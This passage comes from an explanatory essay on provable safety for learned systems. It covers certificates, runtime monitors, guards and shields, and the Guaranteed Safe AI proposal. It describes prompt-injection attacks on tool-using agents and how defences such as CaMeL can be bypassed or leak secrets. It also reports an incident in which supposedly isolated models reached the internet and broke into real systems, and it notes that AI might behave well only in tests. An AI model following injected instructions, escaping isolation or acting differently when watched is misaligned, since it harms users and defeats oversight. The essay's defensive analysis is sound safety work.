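They also tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around some tyres to reach a goal. The controller acted 60 times a second on 45 input numbers, including several past measurements to compensate for delays. It started from a policy trained on recordings of the real car, and the safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three runs, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only an average estimate lost more energy in collisions. But the safety theorem doesn't apply to this controller, because it used a group of neural networks instead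 of the Gaussian process.

Related methods relax some of these requirements. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) needs no resets because it chooses only plans that could return the system to a known safe region under all plausible dynamics. If the noise has a known maximum size, the method also guarantees, with high probability, that the system stays within its limits at every step. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy and returns to it whenever the predicted cost becomes too high. This policy can come from a simulator if the designer knows a limit on the simulator's errors.

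### When the model is wrong

Some errors in a model do not invalidate its certificate. If the car's brakes slow it by 10 m/s² instead of 8, the barrier function B falls instead of staying constant, and the car stops sooner. But on ice, where the car slows by only 2 m/s², B rises by 0.75v per second. At 20 m/s it goes from −5 to zero in about a third of a second, and the proof no longer guarantees the car's safety.

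Designers can leave room for errors. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* requires the Lyapunov function to decrease even under the worst disturbance up to a stated size, which may depend on the state. The disturbance can come from any source, such as a gust of wind, a worn bearing or a mistake in the equations, as long as the combined effect stays within the bound.

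A probabilistic certificate can also fail without an unusually large disturbance. If the robot by the cliff starts stepping towards the edge 30% of the time instead of 25%, V rises by 13% per step on average. The true chance of going over the edge becomes 1.4%, more than three times the certified limit.

Even the right frequency isn't enough if the steps are not independent. Suppose the robot moves towards the edge half the time in windy weather and never in calm weather, and the two kinds of weather are equally common. The overall frequency is still 25%, so a long recording might not reveal the problem. But if the robot starts work at the beginning of a windy spell of 1,000 steps, its chance of going over the edge is about 87%.

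*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that looks for such failures while the system runs by betting imaginary money against the certificate. For the robot, a simple monitor could start with £1 and, before each step, bet a quarter of its money at odds of three to one that the robot will move towards the edge. If the true probability of that move is 25% or less, the bets don't favour the monitor, so its chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, by the same inequality that proves the certificate. The monitor raises an alarm when it has £100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the robot works.

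Giacobbe and colleagues found that their monitors detected failures effectively across a range of test systems, especially when the bets gave more weight to recent observations and those from nearby states. But the monitors need time to gather evidence. If the robot's probability of stepping towards the edge rises to one half, the simple monitor typically takes about 35 steps to raise the alarm, and the robot has a more than one-in-four chance of going over the edge first.

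## Can a verified guard make an unverified learner safe?

A monitor that has to gather evidence before it raises an alarm may be too late to stop a robot from driving off a cliff. A guard instead checks each action before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an accident. Designers need to prove only that the guard is correct, and it can be much smaller and simpler than the learned system that proposes the actions. They don't need to know how the learned system works.

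### A backup controller and a switching rule

Engineers used this design before deep learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. It has two controllers, a high-performance one that is too complicated to verify and a simple backup that engineers can verify. A switching rule determines which one is in control. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose software for normal flight had a backup based on the older 747's control laws.

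The switching rule has to allow for what the network could do before the next check. Suppose a learned network drives the braking car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the guard checks the network's command twice a second. The backup controller brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop the car from that speed. Suppose also that the guard takes over only when the obstacle is within 25 m. If the obstacle is 26 m away at one check, the guard leaves the network in control, and the network could then accelerate at 4 m/s². Half a second later, the car would be travelling at 22 m/s and need 30.25 m to stop, with only 15.5 m left. It would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s (55 km/h), even with the backup controller braking as hard as it can.

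The guard therefore has to check whether the car could still stop after another half-second of whatever the network proposes.

| Proposed command | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from that speed | Minimum distance to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 10.5 m | 22 m/s | 30.25 m | 40.75 m |
| Keep the same speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 25 m | 35 m |
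| Brake at 4 m/s² | 9.5 m | 18 m/s | 20.25 m | 29.75 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 9 m | 16 m/s | 16 m | 25 m |

For example, when the obstacle is 32 m away, the guard lets the network brake gently but replaces a command to keep going or speed up with full braking.

To prove that this works, we call a state recoverable if the backup controller can still stop the car before it hits the obstacle. The car starts in a recoverable state. The guard allows a command only if the car will be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the guard applies full braking, which also leaves the car in a recoverable state. So the car is in a recoverable state at every check, and it never hits the obstacle.

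The argument holds however the network generates its commands, even if the network has a hidden backdoor or always outputs the command most likely to cause a crash. But the argument does depend on how well the brakes work, and every minimum distance in the table is too short on ice.

### Shields and safety filters

For more complicated systems, a program has to work out which states are recoverable. In shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018, the program uses a simplified model with finitely many states.

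Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. On each turn it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. The program starts with all the states in which the car hasn't crashed, and removes those from which every move leads to a crash. One of these is a speed of 2 with no free cells left, because the car can only slow to 1 and would still hit the wall. The program then removes the states from which every move leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed. For example, at a speed of 3 with two free cells left, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2, which uses up both cells and puts it in the state removed earlier. The program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove, and the shield blocks any move that would leave the remaining set.

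This calculation needs only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities. The model can therefore be much cruder than one used for planning, but the list has to be complete.

Safety filters do the same job directly on continuous quantities such as speed and position. Some use barrier functions, and others predict what would happen if the backup controller took over.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a guard need not make learning harder or limit how well the learner can eventually perform, although many researchers have assumed that it does. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that might take the system out of the recoverable states, and no others. A learner that trains with this filter never fails during training, and any algorithm that would converge on ordinary problems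 of this type still converges. The best policy the learner can find, acting through the filter, earns as much discounted reward as the best policy that never fails.

The filter is part of the learner's environment. Every policy is safe when it acts through the filter, and the filter never changes what a safe policy does. The best result with the filter is therefore the best that any safe policy can achieve.

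The comparison is only with safe policies, so the guard still reduces reward if a dangerous shortcut would yield more. The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and that its dynamics never change. Failure has to be impossible, not just very unlikely. If the wind could in principle blow with any force, there might be no recoverable states, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

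Perfect filters are also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous variables, and the simulated robot car in their tests produces more than 40. They therefore trained a backup policy and a network that estimates which states are recoverable, and compared two filters. With the first, which relied on the network's estimates, the car still hit obstacles or crossed the boundary during training, though less often than with two standard methods that had no filter. The second filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the backup policy, to check that the car could stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final policies did at least as well as those from the standard methods.

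The only filter with no violations relied on an explicit model, a simulation that could be exact because the robot's world was itself simulated.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead use a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics during training. The learner may act only if, with high probability, the backup controller could return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. For a simulated hopping robot, the risk limit was one in 10,000 per step, which adds up over 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe for that long.

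In practice the method did better than that. By the end of training it had no failures in any of ten simulated tasks, though it had some early on, before the Gaussian process had learned to estimate its own errors. But a cautious guard can greatly reduce the reward the learner earns. One task rewarded moving a cart at a set speed while keeping a pole balanced on it. Goodall and Belardinelli's method scored 31, compared with 65 for a shield given the exact dynamics and 152 for a method with no shield, which failed in about 2% of runs. On the hopping robot, the guard overrode the learner at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

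The method also needs more prior knowledge than the term "unknown dynamics" suggests. The designer has to supply the backup controller and a region where that controller is certain to be safe. For the hopping robot, the controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics.

### Guards for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that read email or transfer money, for example, so a guard can check each call. Most such guards are meant to stop prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send the user's account number to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow the email's instruction as well as the user's.

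Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a study in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates the user's instructions from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call any tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter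 checks the call and its labels against rules that developers wrote.

For example, the plan might be to read a channel's messages, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model wrote it before any system read the messages. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, but the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, and a rule can forbid sending messages to such addresses.

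CaMeL's developers didn't formally prove that their interpreter enforces the rules, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in it. One is that CaMeL retries when a plan fails, and whether a rule blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret. Over many attempts, an attacker could learn the whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used Lean to prove that it has no gaps of this type. Even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes a plan, the plan has to comply with the rules unless one of its steps explicitly declares untrusted data trustworthy.

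*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a different kind of guarantee. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and guard but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two versions of the user's private data that the reference agent would have kept indistinguishable. Requiring that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data would be too strict, because an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when the user is free.

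The main theorem is that every plan is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the guard permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. As with the car, acting later isn't enough. If the agent reads an email, then looks up a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injected instruction can send the secret before the guard acts.

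The theorem covers a very large class of model behaviours, but not all. Each injected instruction must be a single tool call, and the model must follow these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, so the theorem excludes a model that follows an instruction or ignores it depending on a secret it has read. It also excludes agents that choose each call as they go, as agents typically do.

### How many tasks still succeed

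Dongol points out that a guard that blocks every call is trivially secure, so developers have to measure separately how much the agent can still do.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents that use tools, and it includes attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the gap "comparatively modest". Garby and colleagues found a much larger gap when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved without attacks.

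| Agent | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, rules on | 38% | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues' agent, rules on | 75% | 65% |

With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. These results don't necessarily contradict the 77%, because that figure is for the whole benchmark. With so few tasks, each figure in the table is also uncertain by about 20 to 25 percentage points. But the results suggest that how much usefulness the rules take away depends heavily on the type of task.

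Garby and colleagues' agent solved more tasks partly because its plans are allowed to mark some untrusted data as trusted. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, for example, the plan has to mark the file as trusted. Only two of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded, and in both the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The labels record where text came from, not whether a bill is real, so a stricter version of the agent that blocked the attack also couldn't pay genuine bills from files.

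AgentDojo may also make such defences look better than they are. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request fully specifies. Real agents often have to decide what to do from what they read, such as a configuration file, and they can't do that if a defence makes them ignore untrusted text. The researchers tested eight defences, including on tasks of this kind, and none was highly trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

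Fixing a plan in advance is harder still for an agent that uses a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for everything that might appear, and the plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

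Foerster and colleagues left out rules about data because the same click could log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The isolation stops an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but a misleading web page could still send the agent down the wrong branch of that plan.

### What rules on tool calls can't express

Aljumaily and colleagues tested four guards of increasing strictness on two small language models. Behind the strictest guard, the models attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. The guard didn't reduce how many ordinary tasks the models completed. The smaller model completed more with the guard than without it, because the guard also blocked the model's own mistakes.

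How many attacks the guard stopped depended heavily on its rules. Of 33 variants of the attacks, a guard that checked only which tool the model was calling would have let through 27. Simple checks on the contents of the call reduced this to 18, and the strictest guard let through one.

In the tests with real models, all the attacks that got past the strictest guard were on the same task, writing a report on a pressure reading. The agent had permission to write the report, and the attacker only needed the report to be false. More rules about which calls are allowed wouldn't prevent this.

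Harmful advice is an even clearer case. If a chatbot tells a user with chest pain that there is no need to see a doctor, it hasn't called any tool. Developers could treat the reply as a tool call, but then a rule would have to determine from the text whether the advice is harmful, and nobody has a precise specification of harmful advice.

CaMeL also checks calls one at a time, so its rules can't naturally require that something eventually happens, such as that an agent closes every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add this ability by converting the plan into a finite-state model and checking it against rules in temporal logic before the agent calls any tools. This can prove that the plan always closes the ticket, but not that anyone has dealt with the incident.

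These are all input-output properties. A rule against transferring money to an account number found in an email concerns only what the agent outputs and where the number came from, so a guard can enforce it without a model of the world. Guaranteeing that customers never lose money to fraud would also require knowing which accounts belong to fraudsters.

A human reviewer can judge some things a rule can't, but makes mistakes when tired or hurried. If the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, a model that makes 22 such requests has a 90% chance of getting at least one approved. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without a guard failed against a persistent attacker for this reason. Automatically refusing all requests after the first one or two helped, but the human reviewer was still much less reliable than the guard.

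### What the guard takes for granted

A guarantee that covers every output of the learner still depends on the rest of the system. The car's guard needs correct distance readings and brakes that work as modelled. Garby and colleagues' theorem holds only if developers label every source of data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

Whether a guard prevents leaks also depends on what an attacker can observe. Dongol gives the example of an agent that may send one message after the user approves its exact text. If an injected instruction tries to send a secret, the guard blocks it unless the secret is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them learns whether the secret matches the reply.

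Finally, the learner must have no way to affect the world except through the guard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated models connected to the internet, where they broke into real systems. Anthropic believes this would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

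## Can a model of the open world be good enough for general AI?

The guards on language-model agents enforce rules about outputs, such as which accounts an agent may pay. To block an action because of its effects on people, a guard needs a model that predicts those effects. The best-known plan for building such models is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed in 2024. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has funded research of this kind.

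The proposal combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees to need a model because powerful AI will create conditions that no test covered, and because a system might behave well only in tests. An alternative is to make the AI's policy understandable and prove things about that, but they suspect that a model will often be simpler than the policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a good way of playing it. However, people invented chess and know all its rules, which isn't true of the open world.

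### Levels of model and specification

The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody succeeded in building them.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A trained system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
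| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, perhaps after an AI wrote them |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, as epidemiologists do for epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal with the whole economy or with human users. They suggest having language models write one as a program, which experts could then read.

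Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 has a world model, but Level 5 is far more demanding because its guarantees must hold in every possible world. A program can be guaranteed to print only words from a given list, since that rule doesn't depend on the world. But no system can guarantee at this level that nobody gets poisoned, because any given action would poison someone in some possible world. One system can combine levels, with a very rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

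Specifications have a similar scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 0 there is no specification, at Level 1 a pool of people judges whether the system is safe, and at Level 2 an AI interprets rules in ordinary language. At Level 3, people write formal rules by hand for limited properties, such as a drone staying inside a region. Most of the certified controllers and guards described so far have specifications of this kind. Level 4 uses trained networks to connect terms in a formal rule, such as "person", to things in the world. At Level 5, an AI writes the specification in parts and people check every part. At Level 6, people specify comprehensive safety properties by hand, and Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

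### Small errors add up

A proof about a model applies to the world only while the model is right. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, whatever has happened before. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Steps | Guaranteed safety if ε is 1 in 10,000 | Guaranteed safety if ε is 1 in a million |
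|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 37% |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in a drive across town of about 17 minutes. If its model has a 99.99% chance of being right at each step, and errors are independent, a guarantee that relies on the model holds for the whole drive with a probability of only 37%.

The car's real chance of a safe trip may be much higher, because most errors in a model, such as getting the colour of a passing lorry wrong, don't cause accidents. But the formula has to allow for any error being fatal unless someone can show that it is harmless.

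Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier. But 100 runs of 100 steps together have the same 37% guarantee as one run of 10,000 steps, unless someone improves the model between runs.

Supporting an ε of one in a million takes about three million tested steps without an error, and those steps have to resemble the ones the AI will choose. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that planners tend to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

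For example, suppose a planner compares a million plans, using a model that is right about 99.99% of them but wrongly predicts a wonderful result for the other 100. If no plan is really that good, the planner picks one of those 100, and the system carries it out.

### Viruses, brains and pedestrians

One of the proposal's examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them, and has to verify that each one's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody is close to being able to verify this. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, a verifier would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification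 is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal includes much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Zhu also notes that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

This reply works for a list of known pathogens, because the synthesiser can compare each order with the list without a model of the human body. But this guarantees only what the synthesiser outputs, and a new virus that isn't on the list would get through. A more cautious synthesiser could refuse everything except sequences that biologists already know to be harmless, but it would then refuse most useful new sequences. The proposal's own example covers new sequences, and Dickson's objection still holds for those.

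Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model list everything a person might do, without probabilities, rather than simulate brains. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The verifier would have to check the specification for every possibility. The same method helps with uncertain starting conditions, since a verifier can check every state consistent with a rough measurement.

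For the braking car, this can work well. At 10 m/s, the car stops 1.75 s after an obstacle appears, including its reaction time. Suppose we assume only that pedestrians never move faster than 3 m/s, without predicting what they will do. They can then cover at most 5.25 m before the car stops, so anyone further than that from its path when the obstacle appears can't get in front of it in time.

But a pedestrian on the pavement, one metre from the car's path, could be in front of the car in a third of a second, before the brakes start to act. If the model allows this, the verifier can't approve driving past the pedestrian at any speed. Engineers could assume that people on pavements don't suddenly run into the road, but the proof wouldn't apply when someone did.

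Finding a useful set of possibilities is even harder when the AI acts on people by talking to them. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply might do almost anything, including something terrible, so a verifier that allows for every possible reaction could never approve a reply. To approve any, it would need a limit on how much words can influence people, and nobody knows how to state one.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's 17 authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach is partly meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's response asked how anyone could write a model that covers everything human minds might do, or a specification that rules out exploiting them. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would be included if such systems were used only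 for tasks that people can formally verify. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

The critics' word "risible" is too strong for pedestrians and cars, where a limit on speed is enough for some useful proofs. For persuasion, the critics seem to be right so far. Some supporters would therefore start with tasks that involve little conversation, such as robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a fixed script. This could be valuable, but it would leave the general-purpose assistants that most people now use without guarantees.

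### What counts as harm

Even a perfect model of the world would not specify which outcomes are acceptable. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can be misleading out of context, so a verifier can't identify misinformation by checking whether each item is authentic.

The proposal acknowledges that "harm" is vague. People can often replace it with something easier to measure, but a powerful optimiser may find ways to score well on that measure while still causing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

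Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one formal definition of harm in 2022. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default. But somebody has to choose the default. Suppose a charity stops paying for a patient's medicine and the patient gets worse. The charity has harmed the patient if the default is that it keeps paying, but not if the default is that it never paid.

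Among other ways to make progress, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using many candidate specifications at once instead of trusting a single one. But an AI that has to satisfy all of them may be unable to do much. Suppose there are 100 definitions of harm, each of which allows 90% of useful actions. If they rule out actions independently, only about one useful action in 38,000 satisfies them all. Real definitions would overlap much more, but a verifier that enforces every plausible definition will still reject many good actions.

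Engineers can also specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. For example, they can define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means for a camera system to recognise every pedestrian correctly. This helps a lot when the bad outcome is a physical event, but not with bad advice or misinformation, where people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome.

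The authors also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't specific to their proposal. That is true, but their proposal depends more heavily on getting the statement right. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings can make it less harmful without writing down a definition of harm, though it gets no guarantee.

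### Assumptions in the open

The most general reply to the critics is that every argument for a system's safety assumes something about the world, and a model only makes those assumptions visible. If a manufacturer shows that its safety claim for a car depends on braking at 8 m/s², a regulator can ask whether the car can brake that hard on ice, a question nobody may think to ask if the assumption is implicit in the training data. Governments that don't trust each other could also check the same certificate, as they check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties.

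This is a good reason to write models down. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. This doesn't follow, because the 299 road tests gave a guarantee without a model of tyres or roads. An engineer can have good reason to believe that future roads will resemble the tested ones without being able to predict what happens on any particular road.

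A second argument is that the most dangerous AI systems would need accurate models of the world, so such models must be possible. In many scenarios where people lose control of an AI, the AI carries out complicated plans very reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. This argument resembles the theorem that general agents contain world models, and it does count against the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict.

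But an attacker needs to know much less than a defender. An AI could carry out one harmful plan with a model that covers little beyond that plan, while a verifier has to predict the relevant effects of every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can read. And an AI with a poor model of the world can still cause a disaster by accident.

The critics and supporters also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson takes its supporters to mean failure rates of 0% in the physical world, and notes that no engineered system has been proven to achieve this. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification itself can allow a small probability of harm. The proposal's definition supports this reply, since it allows bounds on probabilities as well as proofs. But the verifier calculates those probabilities from the model, so if the model is wrong,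 the calculated probability of harm can be far too low.

Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, shows how much a correct proof can leave out. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the lander's software, but the proof covered only faults in the program, not the landing or the electronics. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If perfect software had removed that share, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

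Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup if any appeared. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, though one critic who liked the monitoring said a real guarantee would make it pointless. A monitor can check the model's accuracy, as the car's grip sensor does, but its warning may come too late.

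### Other ways to use a model

Some researchers want explicit models but don't require one that covers everything. In 2020, David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis called for a new engineering foundation for autonomous systems that would combine executable models from software engineering with machine learning. For example, a car could use a trained network to recognise what is around it and explicit rules to decide who has right of way. Engineers can prove properties of the rules, but the car's safety also depends on how often the network misses a pedestrian, which they have to measure.

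Bengio proposes keeping many models at once. A Bayesian learner first gives every candidate theory of the world a weight, then raises the weights of theories that predict the data well and lowers the others. Before the AI acts, a guard can estimate the probability of harm under each theory that is still plausible, and block the action if any estimate is too high.

Bengio and colleagues have used this idea to derive bounds on harm. One argument uses the same inequality that limits a gambler's winnings in fair games. If one of the theories is true, the combined weight of the others relative to it behaves like the gambler's money, and is unlikely ever to grow many times over. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below 1% of its starting value is at most 1%. So if the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000, then with 99% confidence its weight never falls below one in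 100,000. The guard can therefore use the highest risk predicted by any theory with at least that weight as an upper bound on the true risk, and with 99% confidence the bound always holds.

This is an unusually strong result, because it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. A theory may predict that the world will change, or that the AI's own actions will change it. But the true theory has to be among the candidates, and the designer has to know a lower limit on its starting weight. If that limit is one in 100,000, up to 100,000 theories could have at least that much weight. The guard has to use the most pessimistic of them, so it blocks an ordinary action if even one predicts that the action will cause a disaster.

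The exact calculation is usually impossible in practice, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights. The approximation should approach the correct answer with more computing, but it is expected to reach it only in the limit. The 99% bound doesn't cover a network whose error is still unknown.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, would build the safety requirements into the planner. In his 2022 design, an AI uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest cost. Some of the costs can't change through learning, so they act as guardrails. The AI can't choose to ignore a guardrail, because it selects every action by minimising those costs.

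However, the guardrails apply to predicted outcomes. If a household robot's model loses track of a child behind a sofa, the guardrails won't penalise a plan that hits the child. LeCun also favours models that predict a simplified summary of the future and leave out unpredictable detail. This makes planning easier, but the design doesn't guarantee that the summary keeps every detail that matters for safety. Such a model would be at Level 1 on the scale for world models.

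### How learned world models fail

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone deliberately looks for weak points in a learned world model. It used Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, two language models trained to predict what a computer will do. An agent could ask such a model what a command would do before running it.

In one of their examples, a script is supposed to clean up old files in a project folder. It finds the folder through a setting that only some machines have. The world model includes the setting, so it predicts a harmless clean-up. On the real machine the setting is missing, and the script deletes system programs instead.

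The researchers had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven possible causes of error. They ran each script on a real system for up to 30 seconds and compared the result with the predictions. The table shows how often the predicted output was wrong.

| Cause of error | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| State of networks, clocks and devices | 95% | 89% |
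| Random or unpredictable order of events | 69% | 91% |
| Missing knowledge of software versions | 59% | 91% |
| Long or endless calculations | 52% | 69% |
| Very long outputs | 75% | 84% |
| Misleading names and patterns | 9% | 69% |
| Instructions hidden in the script | 4% | 45% |

Imgrund and colleagues consider the first four causes fundamental and think developers could in principle fix the other three. Qwen-AgentWorld already does well on the last two, perhaps because it learned to predict what scripts do rather than to follow instructions.

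The highest figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. A predicted output counted as wrong unless it matched exactly, so a model would almost always be marked wrong on a script that prints the current time, though that error is harmless. When the models only had to predict the code that shows whether a script succeeded, they were right 91% and 77% of the time. The researchers didn't publish a complete attack on a working agent, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model.

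Still, the models often erred in the dangerous direction. Of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct code for about half and Code World Model for 1%. In a longer test, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. A guard that relied on either model would approve many scripts that can tie up a computer for hours.

Some of the causes are less fundamental for a model that can predict several possible outcomes instead of just one. In one script, three processes each write a letter, and the order depends on which one the computer runs first. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, but the result was YXZ. Nobody can reliably predict the order, but an explicit model can list all six possibilities, and a verifier can check that none of them is harmful. Similarly, a model that allowed for the missing setting would have shown that the clean-up script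 could delete system programs.

This is the method Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour, and it has the same drawback. With 20 processes instead of three, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the verifier needs a way to check many of them together. If the set includes everything that might be true of an unfamiliar computer, the verifier may also reject most useful commands. Imgrund and colleagues recommend measures such as fixing random values in advance, asking the model for several predictions and limiting how long programs can run. They also advise developers to treat the world model itself as untrusted.

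A learned model can also be accurate about everything it predicts and still leave out a hazard. Wang and colleagues describe models that keep only the information needed to estimate reward, like the one in the game-playing program MuZero. If a robot's reward doesn't depend on whether it breaks a vase, its model may not represent the vase at all. High predictive accuracy therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. The survey recommends comparing the model's predictions for a set of plans with the results in an independent simulator, and checking whether any errors change which plan the system chooses.

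Wang and colleagues also found little evidence about safety over long periods. Most studies test a single version of a system, but developers would update a deployed model many times, and each update could bring back an old error.

### Models that track their own errors

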